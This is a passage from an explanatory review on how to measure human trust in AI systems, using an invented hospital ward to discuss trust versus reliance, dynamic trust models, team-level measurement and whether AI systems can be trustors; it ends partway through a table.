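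Checking is no better as a substitute. Patton found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring of the automation, so people who trusted it more tended to monitor it less, and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioral measure of trust. That average comes from only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from six others. *Show me the evidence* reports a similar correlation, −.29, between trust and use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The relationship seems real, but in both sources trust accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in checking.

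### Why trust and reliance come apart

One reason is that people compare the system with themselves. In one of Patton's experiments, a simulated warehouse job, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high and their confidence in themselves was low. If Ana trusts the system at 5 and her own judgement at 6, while Ben trusts it at 4 and himself at 2, Ben may well follow it more often even though he trusts it less. A questionnaire that covers only the system doesn't measure this self-confidence. Patton also cites evidence that people who do a task by hand before using automation feel more confident in their own performance, so the order of training could change how much people rely on the same system.

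People tend to rely more on automation as their tasks get harder, and Patton suggests that a very difficult task may almost force them to, whatever they think of it. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment Patton describes, a heavier workload didn't change trust or reliance, but people spent less time looking at the automated task. In another, they looked at it less and also trusted it less. Less checking usually goes with more trust, so an overworked nurse who has no time to check could easily be mistaken for a trusting one.

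Some people rely on a system because the alternative is worse. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI, citing its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less, partly because of social barriers to asking. Ana's reliance on the system at 3 a.m., with no doctor free on the ward, might similarly reflect the staffing rota.

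Risk can lower both trust and reliance. Ebinger and colleagues had drivers use the automated car in sunshine and then in heavy rain, with the car drifting slightly toward the lane marking and half of the drivers' payment apparently at stake. In the riskier drive, people reported less trust, took over more often and watched the road more. But the earlier studies they review had mixed results on whether risk changes reliance. In one, people followed navigation suggestions just as much when more was at stake.

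*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI system and found that only trust in its competence predicted reliance, with a modest standardized weight of .209. A person's opinion before the conversation had more than twice that weight (.479). A questionnaire that averages competence with friendliness would therefore obscure the dimension of trust that predicted reliance in this study.

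Trust and reliance can respond differently to the same change in the machine. Patton and Wickens found that raising a system's reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, only dependence responded to the change in reliability. In either case, a researcher who measured only one of the two would misjudge the effect of the change.

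### A model of how trust changes

Most studies measure trust once, at the end. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) follows it from one event to the next, using a model that predicts a person's trust from the machine's record of successes and failures. The model reflects three earlier findings: a person's current trust depends on their trust a moment before, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with experience.

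The model treats trust as a number between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). It describes the likely values with a Beta distribution, a curve over that range whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. (This α has nothing to do with Cronbach's alpha.) They work like running tallies of good and bad experience, and the predicted trust is the good tally's share of the total:

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

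Each success adds a weight, wˢ, to α, and each failure adds a weight, wᶠ, to β. We can apply the weights from Guo and Yang's illustration, 20 and 50, to Ana.

Suppose Ana starts with α = 60 and β = 40, so her trust is 60/100 = .60. The system then gets a patient right, which raises α to 80 and her trust by .07, to 80/120 = .67. Next it gets a patient wrong, which raises β to 90 and lowers her trust by .20, to 80/170 = .47. It would take five successes in a row to bring her trust back to .67.

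Early events matter more than late ones, because the tallies grow. If the system had begun with 20 successes in a row, Ana's trust would be 460/500 = .92, and a failure would then lower it only to 460/550 = .84.

After many patients, the starting tallies hardly matter, and trust settles near a value that depends on the system's reliability, r:

long-run trust = r × wˢ / (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ)

For a system that is right 80% of the time, this gives 16/(16 + 10) = .62. With equal weights it would be .80. So if a trust rating is an estimate of how often the system is right, anyone who weights failures more heavily than successes will under-trust it, however long they work together. But Ana's rating may not be that kind of estimate. She might know that the system is right 80% of the time and still rate her trust at .62 because its mistakes harm children.

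Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each worked with four simulated threat-detecting drones for 100 rounds and rated their trust after every round. The researchers estimated each person's weights and starting tallies from the first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, using the other 38 people's data to estimate typical values. The model's average error was .072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with .101 and .139 for two older models. To allow the comparison, Guo and Yang limited all three models to the drones' record of successes and failures. One of the older models normally also uses the person's actions, such as taking over, so it might have done better with that information.

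The model did not fit everybody. Some people's trust swung up and down much more than it predicted, and four people reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang called these groups oscillators and disbelievers. Ebinger and colleagues' results may also conflict with the model. They asked drivers to rate their trust eight times per drive and made the car swerve strongly into the next lane either early or late. Trust fell at once and later recovered fully, as the model allows, but they found no effect of timing, whereas the model implies that a later failure should matter less. However, with 40 drivers split between the two timings, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

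The model's assumptions would be harder to meet on a ward. It assumes that the system's ability stays constant and that each result is a clear success or failure the person sees immediately. Ana may learn only days later whether a treatment worked, and an update could change the system in the meantime. The model also leaves out anything she hears about the system from Ben and Cy.

### Inferring trust from the body

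Another way to track trust without interrupting people is to infer it from physiological signals. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had 12 people work with a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. They recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, button clicks, and brain activity, which they measured both electrically and through blood oxygen. Every 45 seconds the task paused and people rated their trust on a slider, which produced 2,304 ratings.

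The resulting model explained about 64% of the variation in ratings from held-back rounds, with a typical error of .13 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is impressive, but the held-back rounds came from the same 12 people used to build the model. The model also used their answers to background questionnaires. With so few participants, those answers could help it identify the participant and predict that person's usual level of trust. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that the model has not yet been tested on new people.

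Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, avoided comparing people by building a separate model for each one. Ten students wore caps with 62 electrodes while a simulated robot arm stacked cubes with either 90% or 30% accuracy, and they moved a slider whenever their trust changed. Measures of how brain regions act together predicted the ratings better than signal strength alone. To use this method on the ward, a researcher would need to record Ana's brain activity and collect her ratings before predicting anything about her. In both studies the researchers judged success by agreement with self-reports, so physiological measures can at best replace those reports, not correct them.

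### Chiou and Lee's objection to calibration

Erin Chiou and John Lee argued in 2021 that calibration is too narrow an idea. Lee had co-written the 2004 review that did much to establish calibration as a goal. Calibration treats trust as an estimate of how reliable a machine is. Chiou and Lee argue that trust grows out of repeated interactions in which the person and the machine affect each other, and that it depends on the goals each is pursuing. They therefore want designers to attend to responsivity, or how well the machine adapts to the person and the situation. The National Academies committee adopted much of their argument.

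Suppose two systems are each right for 80 patients in 100. When Ana objects that a child has vomited the last dose, one repeats its recommendation and the other revises it. Ana has good reason to prefer working with the second, even though both have the same measured reliability.

Chiou and Lee also propose describing work by its situation structure, a small table of the choices open to each party and the outcome of each combination. Such tables can show when it makes sense to rely on a machine that performs worse than the person. Suppose Ana would be right 90% of the time if she spent ten minutes on a routine case, but another patient is getting worse and needs those ten minutes. Following the system may then be better, although a researcher who scored only the routine case could count it as over-reliance.

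The tables also show where goals conflict. If the hospital set up the system to save its strongest antibiotics for the worst infections, a recommendation could be right for the hospital and wrong for Ana's patient. Whether the system is "right 80% of the time" would then depend on whose goal a researcher used. The committee adds that people may distrust a system that performs well because they can't see the information it acts on.

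These are good reasons to look beyond calibration, but it still matters. Whether Ana should hand over the routine case depends heavily on how often the system is right. It may be worth it at 80%, but probably isn't at 40%. Responsivity can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. A system that politely gave way whenever a nurse objected might feel like a better partner without reducing mistakes, and Cy's 15 patients would still have had the wrong treatment. A researcher can accept Chiou and Lee's point and still count right and wrong advice separately, as long as the study also states whose goals define "right" and what else the person had to do at the time.

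The committee notes that their model describes one person and one machine and does not address trust in groups of three or more.

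## When one person's score is not enough

An accurate questionnaire score for Ana's trust in the ward's system can still give a researcher too little information about the ward, for three reasons. The score leaves out the other people who shaped her trust. It leaves out her trust in anyone or anything besides the system. It also can't show how her trust relates to Ben's and Cy's, which may affect patients more than any one rating. These gaps have different remedies, most of which don't require a new kind of trust measure.

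### Other people as causes

Most studies explain a person's trust by looking at the person, the machine and the setting. But the National Academies committee says research since 2004 has consistently found that other people who might use a system also influence trust in it. The committee thinks this influence may grow as AI systems take on more autonomous roles.

In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) looked at how other people affect a person's trust in an AI system. "Supradyadic" means going beyond the pair, here one person and one system. He used accounts of real work from an earlier study, in which researchers asked people who had worked in US military and intelligence organizations to describe an incident where they gained or lost trust in an AI system. This method is called the critical incident technique. In the 30 incidents, supplied by 29 people, Dorton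 identified 27 interactions in which other people affected the participant's trust in the AI: 17 before the participant used it, 7 during use and 3 afterwards.

| When | What affected the participant's trust | Cases | What it might look like on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Whether users or experts helped develop the AI | 10 | Ana learns that no nurse helped to design the system |
| Before use | How well people labeled or entered its data | 7 | Ana hears that rushed trainees labeled the patient records |
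| During use | Whether people not using the AI confirmed its output | 4 | A laboratory finds the infection that the system had flagged |
| During use | Colleagues' inability to spot its errors | 2 | Cy no longer recognizes a wrong dose |
| During use | Technical help close at hand | 1 | An engineer works down the hall |
| After use | Colleagues misusing its output | 2 | Staff act on a recommendation after a test has disproved it |
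| After use | No way to send feedback to the developers | 1 | Ana reports a fault and finds that nobody collects reports |

One participant said of the people who had labeled an AI's training data, "I don't think they understood the need for quality". The participant began to lose trust because of the labelers' work, before the AI had given any advice.

The counts don't show how common such influences are. The 27 interactions came from fewer than 27 incidents, because some incidents contained more than one. The participants were also explaining their changes of mind from memory, and people can be wrong about why they came to trust something.

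Dorton puts the argument in two formulas. The usual dyadic account is:

Tᵤᴱ(A) ~ f(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ)

Here T is the trust of a user, u, in an AI agent, A, within an environment, E. Each v is the level of one factor that affects trust, such as the AI's reliability, and f is some unspecified way of combining the factors. Dorton's wider account adds other people:

Tᵤᴱ(A) ~ f(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ, h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

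Each h is the level of one interaction that other people have with the AI, such as how carefully they labeled its data. In both versions, the left side of the formula is one user's trust in one agent, which an ordinary questionnaire can measure. Dorton's proposal changes only which causes of that trust researchers should record.

Dorton calls the wider formula a "folk theory" and probably still a gross oversimplification, and raises two more serious doubts. First, bad data may only be a sign of poor performance, which dyadic models already include. If Ana hears that trainees mislabeled the records, she may conclude only that the system makes more mistakes. Second, trust may be the wrong concept for some of these cases, and "fitness", or how well a machine suits the work, may describe them better. For example, a system that no nurse helped to design may well be a poor fit for nursing.

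These doubts could apply to much of the evidence. The 7 cases about data are the ones Dorton has in mind as performance information, and the 4 confirmations seem open to the same reading, since they told participants whether the AI had been right. If the 10 cases about development concern fitness, the doubts leave only 6 of the 27 cases unaffected. But however the cases are classified, a researcher who recorded only Ana's own use of the system would miss all 27.

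Guo and Yang's model of changing trust shows how this omission can mislead a researcher. In that example, Ana started with tallies of 60 and 40, and so with a trust of .60. Suppose Ben tells her about a mistake the system made with one of his patients, and she weighs it as heavily as one she experienced herself. Her trust falls to 60/150, or .40. A researcher with only Ana's record would see a large drop with no apparent cause, and might wrongly conclude that her ratings are erratic. Experiments can test for this kind of influence by varying what one person tells another about a system.

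### Trust in the people around the system

Asking people how much they trust a system can't show whether their trust in the person using it has changed. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, where 157 people played students planning their courses with an advisor. In some versions the advisor missed an invalid course, and then either an AI assistant caught the mistake or the advisor found it in a rule book, so every student ended up with a correct schedule.

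Participants then rated the advisor on three items: whether the advisor was trustworthy, whether they felt good relying on the advisor and whether they could trust the advisor's information. Those who had seen an AI assistant also rated the assistant, and the advisor and assistant as a team, on the same items.

*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design in medicine. In it, 166 people imagined being a patient while watching a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician made either two mistakes or none, and the final scan was always good. In pooled data from the 219 people across both studies who had seen an AI assistant, the expert's mistakes lowered all three ratings of the expert but had no significant effect on any rating of the AI or the pair. A researcher who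 had asked only about the AI would have found no sign that the mistakes affected trust.

Kim and colleagues did not test whether the mistakes lowered trust in the expert significantly more than trust in the AI. The AI was also always right, which gave people little reason to change their opinion of it. The evidence on the pair is mixed, because the mistakes did lower two of the three team ratings in the advising study alone. The participants received the service, so their answers are closer to those of the ward's patients than to those of Ana, Ben and Cy.

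How an AI system is used can also change what people think of the professional. In the medical study, people rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when the AI monitored the whole scan, 4.99 when the technician had to call on it, and 4.61 when there was no AI. In the advising study, the corresponding ratings differed little (5.73, 5.67 and 5.87). A hospital that surveyed patients only about the AI would miss this effect.

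In Dorton's cases, two participants reported losing trust in an AI because their colleagues could no longer spot its errors. They may have meant that they trusted the colleagues less, or that they trusted the colleagues and the AI less as a team. Separate questions would have shown which.

### One-person studies that use the language of teams

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, argue that a study should say whether "trust" means trust in the AI, a human teammate, the mixed team or the organization that deploys the system. They read the full text of 86 papers on people working with AI and recorded who took part and what the papers reported. In 27 of the papers, one person worked with an AI, and in 23, several people worked as peers.

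Fourteen of the 27 one-person studies and 20 of the 23 studies of several people used at least one team-level term, such as "teamwork" or "coordination", for their outcomes or claims. A search for evidence on "team performance" could therefore easily mix the two kinds of study. Shi and colleagues give the example of endoscopists who reviewed videos of lesions with AI support and four-person intensive care teams who worked with an AI agent. Only the intensive care study observed clinicians coordinating with one another.

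These figures describe the 86 papers and can't be generalized to the whole field, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose papers that covered varied arrangements where comparisons were likely to go wrong. A keyword rule assigned the outcome terms to levels, and it can't distinguish outcomes a paper measured from those it only mentioned. Some of the 14 papers may have used "collaboration" loosely, without claiming anything about a team. Sorting the papers by type of arrangement also required judgement, and two of the coders agreed on only 9 of 16 papers before a lead reviewer settled the disagreements.

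A second review also found that studies of "human-AI teams" often include only one person. For *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) searched for experiments with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. Of the 53 papers they analyzed, 34 paired one person with one AI system. The next most common arrangement, two people with one AI system, appeared in seven.

Titles and abstracts are a poor guide to which kind of study a paper reports. Shi and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sort the 86 papers without the full texts. In two runs each, the models recognized 19 to 21 of the 27 one-person studies but only 11 to 13 of the 23 studies of peer teams. Most of the papers had no abstract, which made the task hard, but a reader who relies on titles faces much the same difficulty.

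Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, for example whether it was private or shared. If the recommendation appears only on Ana's screen, her trust can affect Ben and Cy only through what she says and does. If all three see it, they can compare their opinions of the same advice. If her manager also sees whether she followed it, she may follow advice she doesn't trust. The same score from Ana would have different consequences in each case, and readers of most of the papers can't tell which case applied.

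### Equal averages, different teams

Suppose the three nurses on one ward rate the system 4, 4 and 4 out of 7, while those on another, with the same average, rate it 7, 4 and 1. To see what the difference could mean for patients, assume that trust fully determines checking. A nurse who rates the system 7 checks none of its recommendations, one who rates it 4 checks a random half, and one who rates it 1 checks everything. Assume too that checking always exposes a mistake. (Real nurses are much less predictable, since trust is only a weak guide to reliance.)

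The table shows how many of the system's mistakes get past the nurses when it makes 20 mistakes with each group of patients.

| How the nurses share the work | Ratings of 4, 4, 4 | Ratings of 7, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each nurse treats a separate group of patients | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 of 60 | 20 + 10 + 0 = 30 of 60 |
| All three see the same patients, and any of them can stop a mistake | 2.5 of 20 on average | 0 of 20 |
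| One nurse is alone on the night shift | 10 of 20, whoever is on duty | 20, 10 or 0 of 20, depending on who is on duty |

When the nurses work separately, the average score predicts how many mistakes the ward misses in total, although on the second ward all the risk falls on the patients of two nurses. The average is misleading when all three nurses see the same patients. Each mistake on the first ward then has a one-in-eight chance of getting past everyone (½ × ½ × ½), while no mistake gets past everyone on the second ward because one nurse checks everything. That nurse also does most of the extra work, and may tire of it or defer to a more senior colleague who rates the system 7.

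The three nurses on a ward might instead have to agree on a treatment. Those on the first ward would start with similar views of the system's advice, while those on the second would probably argue about it. If all three nurses on the second ward are judging the same system on the same patients and use the rating scale in the same way, at least one of them must also be badly calibrated, which the average of 4 doesn't show.

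Research on human teams suggests that differences in trust between members affect performance. De Jong and Dirks (2012), in *Beyond Shared Perceptions of Trust and Monitoring in Teams*, studied the spread of trust within teams as well as its average. According to Costa, Fulmer and Anderson (2018), in *Trust in Work Teams*, the study found that trust improved a team's performance only when members' levels of trust differed little. De Jong, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Consensus Within Culturally Diverse Teams*, found in 120 work teams, and again in 95 teams of MBA students, that teams performed better when their members had similar levels of trust in the team.

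These studies were about trust between people. Disagreement about a machine may work differently, and could even help by keeping at least one person skeptical, as the ward example shows. In both cases, though, the average alone may be a poor predictor.

Three ordinary ratings of the system will show the pattern without a new questionnaire, as long as every nurse answers and the researcher records who works with whom. A survey that samples one nurse per ward, or reports one average for the hospital, won't show it.

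### Why a finding about people may not hold for teams

A link between trust and results among individual nurses may not hold when wards are compared. In the invented figures below, the link reverses. Each ward has three nurses, and the last two columns give the ward's averages.

| Ward | Nurses' trust (1 to 7) | Patients each nurse treats correctly | Average trust | Average treated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
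| North | 2, 3, 4 | 84%, 86%, 88% | 3 | 86% |
| East | 3, 4, 5 | 79%, 81%, 83% | 4 | 81% |
| South | 4, 5, 6 | 74%, 76%, 78% | 5 | 76% |

Within each ward, a nurse who rates their trust in the system one point higher treats 2 percentage points more of their patients correctly. Between wards, the share of patients treated correctly is 5 percentage points lower for each additional point of average trust. A researcher who pooled all nine nurses and ignored the wards would find a decrease of 1.5 percentage points per point of trust, which matches neither the relationship within wards nor the one between them.

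Both relationships can be real because they have different causes. Nurses on the same ward have similar patients and staffing, so comparing them holds those things roughly constant, while comparing wards does not. South may have the sickest patients and the fewest staff, and its nurses may have come to trust the system because they have no time to do without it. Some causes also exist only for a group. If everybody on a ward trusts the system, each nurse may skip checking its output because they assume a colleague has done it.

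The atomistic fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relationship among individuals also holds among groups. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) gives the example of heart disease. Within each country, people with higher incomes may be less likely to die of it, but richer countries may still have more deaths because their people eat more fast food and red meat. A relationship across people can also reverse within each person. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) point out in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that people who drink more coffee could be less neurotic than others even if coffee made each of them more neurotic.

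Complete reversals may be fairly rare. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which they occurred in 1.67% of small tables of random data. But a relationship can also mislead without reversing. It could be strong when individual nurses are compared and absent when wards are compared, and a study of nurses alone wouldn't show the difference.

A team's result can also differ from what its members know. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AI agents. If one member had the right answer but the team didn't give it, the researchers counted the team's own answer as wrong. Measuring that member's judgement, or their trust in the agents, would not have predicted the score.

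### The case for staying with the dyad

The dyadic score is still worth keeping, most simply because researchers can use it to answer a clear question about one person and one system. Shi and colleagues accept that one-person studies can directly support conclusions about advice, reliance and calibration. The National Academies committee notes that studying pairs makes clear how the structure of an interaction affects trust, an effect that studies of larger groups usually leave implicit.

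Researchers can also account for missing causes by adding predictors, as Dorton's wider formula does. They could ask Ana what she has heard about the system and who she thinks built it, and keep her trust as the outcome. This suits most of Dorton's evidence, because 17 of the 27 interactions took place before the participant used the AI. Ana's opinion can't change how trainees labeled the records years ago, so the influence runs only from the labeling to her trust.

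Adding predictors works less well when colleagues influence each other. If Ana's doubts make Ben doubtful, and his doubts then reinforce hers, Ben's trust is partly a result of Ana's trust, which it is supposed to explain. The two nurses' answers are also no longer independent, so the study contains less information than it would with the same number of independent answers. Researchers then need to measure both nurses repeatedly or control what each hears from the other.

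Missing referents are also easy to add. Kim and colleagues covered the expert, the AI and the pair with nine items, but each answer still recorded one person's trust in one referent.

Claims about teams require many more participants, because researchers have to count teams instead of people. Ninety nurses in wards of three make only 30 wards. A study of 90 independent people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .29, but with 30 teams the correlation would have to be about .49 for the same chance. A researcher who doesn't need a conclusion about teams would lose a good deal of precision by designing the study to reach one.

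### A test for when one score is enough

To decide whether one person's score is enough, a researcher can write down the claim the study should support, then imagine that Ana's score stays the same while everything else changes, including what her colleagues think, say and do, and what she thinks of them. If the claim would still be true, her score is enough. If not, the researcher also needs to measure whatever could make it false.

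| Claim | What could make it false while Ana's scores stay the same | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ana trusts the new version of the system more than the old one. | Nothing | Ana's trust in each version |
| Her trust rose because its advice got better. | Ben praised the new version before she tried it | Also what she heard from others |
| She is happy for colleagues to use it on her patients. | She doubts that Cy checks its advice | Also her trust in each colleague using the system |
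| The ward will catch the system's mistakes. | Ben and Cy check nothing | All three nurses' trust and checking, and who reviews whose work |
| Wards that trust the system more treat patients better. | Ana's ward is unusual | Trust and results on many wards |

Whether one person's score is enough depends on how people work as well as on the wording of the claim. If Ana is the only nurse who sees the recommendations, and nobody reviews her decisions, then measuring her trust and choices may be enough to support a claim about whether her patients get the right treatment. If the hospital puts the recommendations on a screen that all three nurses can see, Ben can stop a mistake that Ana missed, so the claim also depends on him.

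## Choosing whose trust in what to measure

If Ana's trust in one system is not enough for a study, the researcher has to choose what else to measure, and even a small team offers many options. Suppose only Ana and Ben work the night shift, and the hospital has added a second AI system alongside the one that recommends treatments. The new monitoring system tracks patients' heart rate, breathing and temperature, warns the nurses when a patient gets worse, and passes its readings to the treatment system.

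Each of the four members could trust each of the other three, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 trust relations. The members also form six pairs, such as Ben and the treatment system, and each member could trust each pair, which adds 4 × 6 = 24 relations. Each member could also trust the team as a whole, which adds 4 and brings the total to 40.

| Trustor | Trustee | Relations | How a researcher could find out |
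|---|---|---|---|
| Ana or Ben | The other nurse | 2 | Ask |
| Ana or Ben | One AI system | 4 | Ask |
| Ana or Ben | A pair that includes the trustor | 6 | Ask |
| Ana or Ben | A pair of other members | 6 | Ask, if the trustor has seen that pair at work |
| Ana or Ben | The whole team | 2 | Ask |
| An AI system | One nurse | 4 | Infer from its records, or from whom it warns |
| An AI system | The other AI system | 2 | Infer from how much weight it gives the other's output |
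| An AI system | A pair | 12 | Infer, though few systems are likely to keep such an estimate |
| An AI system | The whole team | 2 | Infer, with the same difficulty |

For a team of n members, the total is n(n − 1) + n × n(n − 1)/2 + n. If Cy joins the night shift as a fifth member, the total rises from 40 to 75. Nobody should try to measure all of these, but a researcher who lists them can choose which to leave out.

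### What Ana and Ben can report

Half of the 40 relations have a nurse as trustor, so a researcher can measure them by asking the nurses, but this can take many questions. Ana is the trustor in ten relations, with three members, six pairs and the team as trustees. If she answered Jian's 12 items for each, she would answer 120 questions. Chung and colleagues measured fewer relations in an experiment where 30 teams, each of two people and two software agents, moved colored blocks to a drop zone. After every trial, each person rated their trust in each teammate and in the team. These ratings cover 8 of the 20 relations that have a person as trustor, and leave out the pairs.

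Ana also can't judge how well the two AI systems work together if they exchange readings in the background without her seeing it. If she is asked, her answer will be a guess.

Privacy is a problem in small teams. Suppose the researcher tells the hospital that the two nurses' average trust in each other is 4 out of 7. Ana, who gave Ben a 6, can then work out that he gave her a 2. Nurses who foresee this may give polite answers instead of honest ones, so it is safer to report such ratings only as averages across many teams.

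Ana's answers about the two AI systems may not be independent either. Researchers disagree about whether people trust several agents as one system or judge each separately. Chung and Yang studied this by having people evaluate one agent in the presence of another. According to Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026), some people's views of the two agents moved together (assimilation), others' moved in opposite directions (contrast), and some people showed no bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast. A single question about "the AI" would therefore suit some nurses but misrepresent others. It is better to ask about each system by name and vary the order of the questions.

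### Three kinds of referent

Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, give a detailed theory of these relations, which they also explain using a team of two people and two AI systems. They define team trust as a shared perception of trust toward the whole team, including its AI members. They propose that members form trust toward individuals, dyads and the team.

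They began with a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a topic. It covered peer-reviewed work from 2000 to 2021 and returned 186 articles, 43 from psychology and 143 from computer science. Only four met their criteria, which excluded studies that looked only at a user's trust in an AI agent or an agent's trust in a user. Two of the four were theoretical papers. One of these, by Ulfert and Georganta themselves, was the only one of the four to base its definition on organizational research about team trust. The other two were experiments, one measuring a person's trust in another team member and the other a person's trust in the team. Neither measured a perception shared by several members.

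The search ended five years ago, so the count of four is out of date, but the gap it exposed remains. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI agents, reports that researchers typically measure team trust by whether people trust the agents. Some infer it from whether people accept the agents, prefer them or feel satisfied with them. Either approach would cover at most 4 of the 40 relations on the night shift.

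Ulfert and colleagues split trust in any referent into two beliefs, one about the referent's trustworthiness and one about the trust relationship with that referent. For example, "Ben is able to do this" expresses the first belief and "I trust Ben" expresses the second. Ana could hold the first without the second if she rated Ben's ability, integrity and benevolence highly but had never been through an emergency with him.

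This is rather circular as a definition, because it makes trust in Ben partly a belief about trust in Ben. It also treats perceived trustworthiness as part of trust, whereas Mayer and colleagues treat it as a cause. A researcher who adopted the definition could not ask whether Ana trusts Ben because she thinks he is able, since thinking him able would already be part of trusting him. The distinction is still useful for writing questions, as long as the researcher scores the two kinds of answer separately.

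In this theory, "dyadic trust" consists of what both members believe about their pair, not one member's trust in the other. For example, Ana may think Ben is an excellent nurse but that the two of them work badly together because each assumes the other has checked the dose. Ulfert and colleagues blur this difference by calling trust toward dyads "interpersonal trust", which usually means trust in another person. Researchers who report "dyadic trust" should therefore quote the question they asked.

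Ulfert and colleagues' most useful proposal for measurement is that a member's trust in the team also depends on pairs that the member does not belong to. If Ana often sees Ben accept recommendations without reading them, she may trust the team less, even though her opinions of Ben as a nurse and of the treatment system have not changed. A researcher who asked her only about individual members would miss the reason. The paper presents no data to test this proposal.

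### People outside the team, and changes over time

Ulfert and colleagues limit their theory to the trust that members form when a team is new. Huang and colleagues take a wider view in *Distributed dynamic team trust in human, artificial intelligence, and robot teaming* (2020). They argue that each stakeholder's trust in an AI system affects that person's work, their trust in the other stakeholders, and how much the others trust the system. They criticize traditional measures for being mostly static and covering only one user's trust in one agent. Their alternative, distributed dynamic team trust, treats trust as spread over a network of people and machines and changing over time.

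*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as a four-step process: identify the context, identify the stakeholders, define the trust relationships among them, and measure those relationships. Identifying the stakeholders before defining the relationships adds people from outside the night shift. The doctor on call, the ward's manager and the engineer who maintains the systems could each affect whether the nurses rely on a recommendation. Adding these three to the four members raises the number of directed pairs from 12 to 42.

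Ulfert and colleagues' list is a good basis for a survey in the week a hospital introduces a system. Huang and colleagues' approach suits a study that follows a ward for months to explain why trust rose or fell. It takes much more work, because researchers have to measure the network repeatedly, and it offers little guidance on which relations to leave out.

One way to narrow the list is to ask how much trust a particular task needs, as Webb and Hunt (2026) suggest in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*. They write about robots in dangerous work such as search and rescue, where the same person and robot may trust each other enough for one job but not for another. Ana may trust the monitoring system enough to let it take routine readings at 2 a.m., but not enough to stop a drug because of one. A researcher who starts from the task can leave out any relation the task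 doesn't use, and ask Ana whether she trusts the system enough for this task instead of how much she trusts it in general.

### Can an AI system be a trustor?

In the other half of the 40 relations, the trustor is an AI system, and it is disputed whether these relations are trust. Ulfert and colleagues say that AI systems can be trustors. In their example, an emergency follows a night shift, and the AI member of a nursing team has to estimate which nurses are still physically and mentally fit to act. It can base these estimates on its own past interactions, what others report and a person's reputation. The resulting "degree of trust" helps to determine whether it relies on that person or asks somebody else, much as trust does for people.

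One can object that the system only computes an estimate of reliability. Suppose the monitoring system has recorded that Ben responds in time to 95% of its warnings. Its designers have set the harm of a missed warning at 100 and the harm of also paging the doctor at 4. Relying on Ben alone has an expected harm of 5% × 100 = 5, which is more than 4, so the system also pages the doctor. If Ben responded to 97% of warnings, the expected harm would be 3 and the system would warn only him. The estimate and the two harm values fully explain what the system does, and calling the 95% "trust" adds no further predictions.

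The number that Guo and Yang's model produces only approximates a person's trust. Ana can also feel let down by Ben, decide that he was dishonest rather than slow, or forgive him. The monitoring system could keep the same tallies about Ben that the model uses, and a defender could argue that this makes its trust like Ana's, but the system would have only the number, with no attitude behind it.

Hunt and colleagues propose that each team member, human or robot, track every teammate's capability, predictability and integrity. A robot would judge integrity from actions in context, such as whether a teammate acted selfishly when it could have helped someone, so it would not need a theory of what the teammate was thinking. These estimates cover more than reliability, but the robot is still estimating how well a teammate's conduct fits goals and principles that people have set. Webb and Hunt leave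 judgements about values to the human members.

Systems built on language models are a harder case. They may contain no explicit number for Ben but can still give a rating when asked how far they trust him. A researcher could check whether that rating predicts behavior, for instance whether the system double-checks more of Ben's entries after rating him lower. The rating is just text unless it predicts behavior, in which case the system has something that works like an attitude.

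Whether that counts as trust then depends on what "vulnerable" means, which no measurement can settle. Lee and See's definition requires that the trustor could be harmed. If Ben misses a warning, the patient suffers but the monitoring system loses nothing. AI systems can count as trustors if having a goal that can fail is a kind of vulnerability, but not if vulnerability requires having something of one's own to lose.

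For a study of the ward, "the system's estimate of Ben's reliability" is a clearer label, and the estimate is best kept separate from the nurses' ratings. Ulfert and colleagues themselves note that people's ratings are usually averages of several items while an AI system's evaluation is a percentage, and that it is unclear how to compare or weight them. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate the team 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the system's estimate is 95%, which converts to 6.7 on that scale. The average of the three is 4.2, so the team would appear to lean toward trust although both people in it are doubtful.

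The estimate is still worth recording because it affects the nurses. If the monitoring system's estimate of Ben is too low, the system will keep bypassing him and paging the doctor. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* describes a system's trust in people as neglected, and suggests that some doubt about people may even be useful.

### "I trust the AI" and "we trust the AI"

The wording of a question has to match the relation the researcher has chosen. A statement about trust has a trustor and a trustee, and changing either one changes what the statement measures.

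| | About the AI system | About the team |
|---|---|---|
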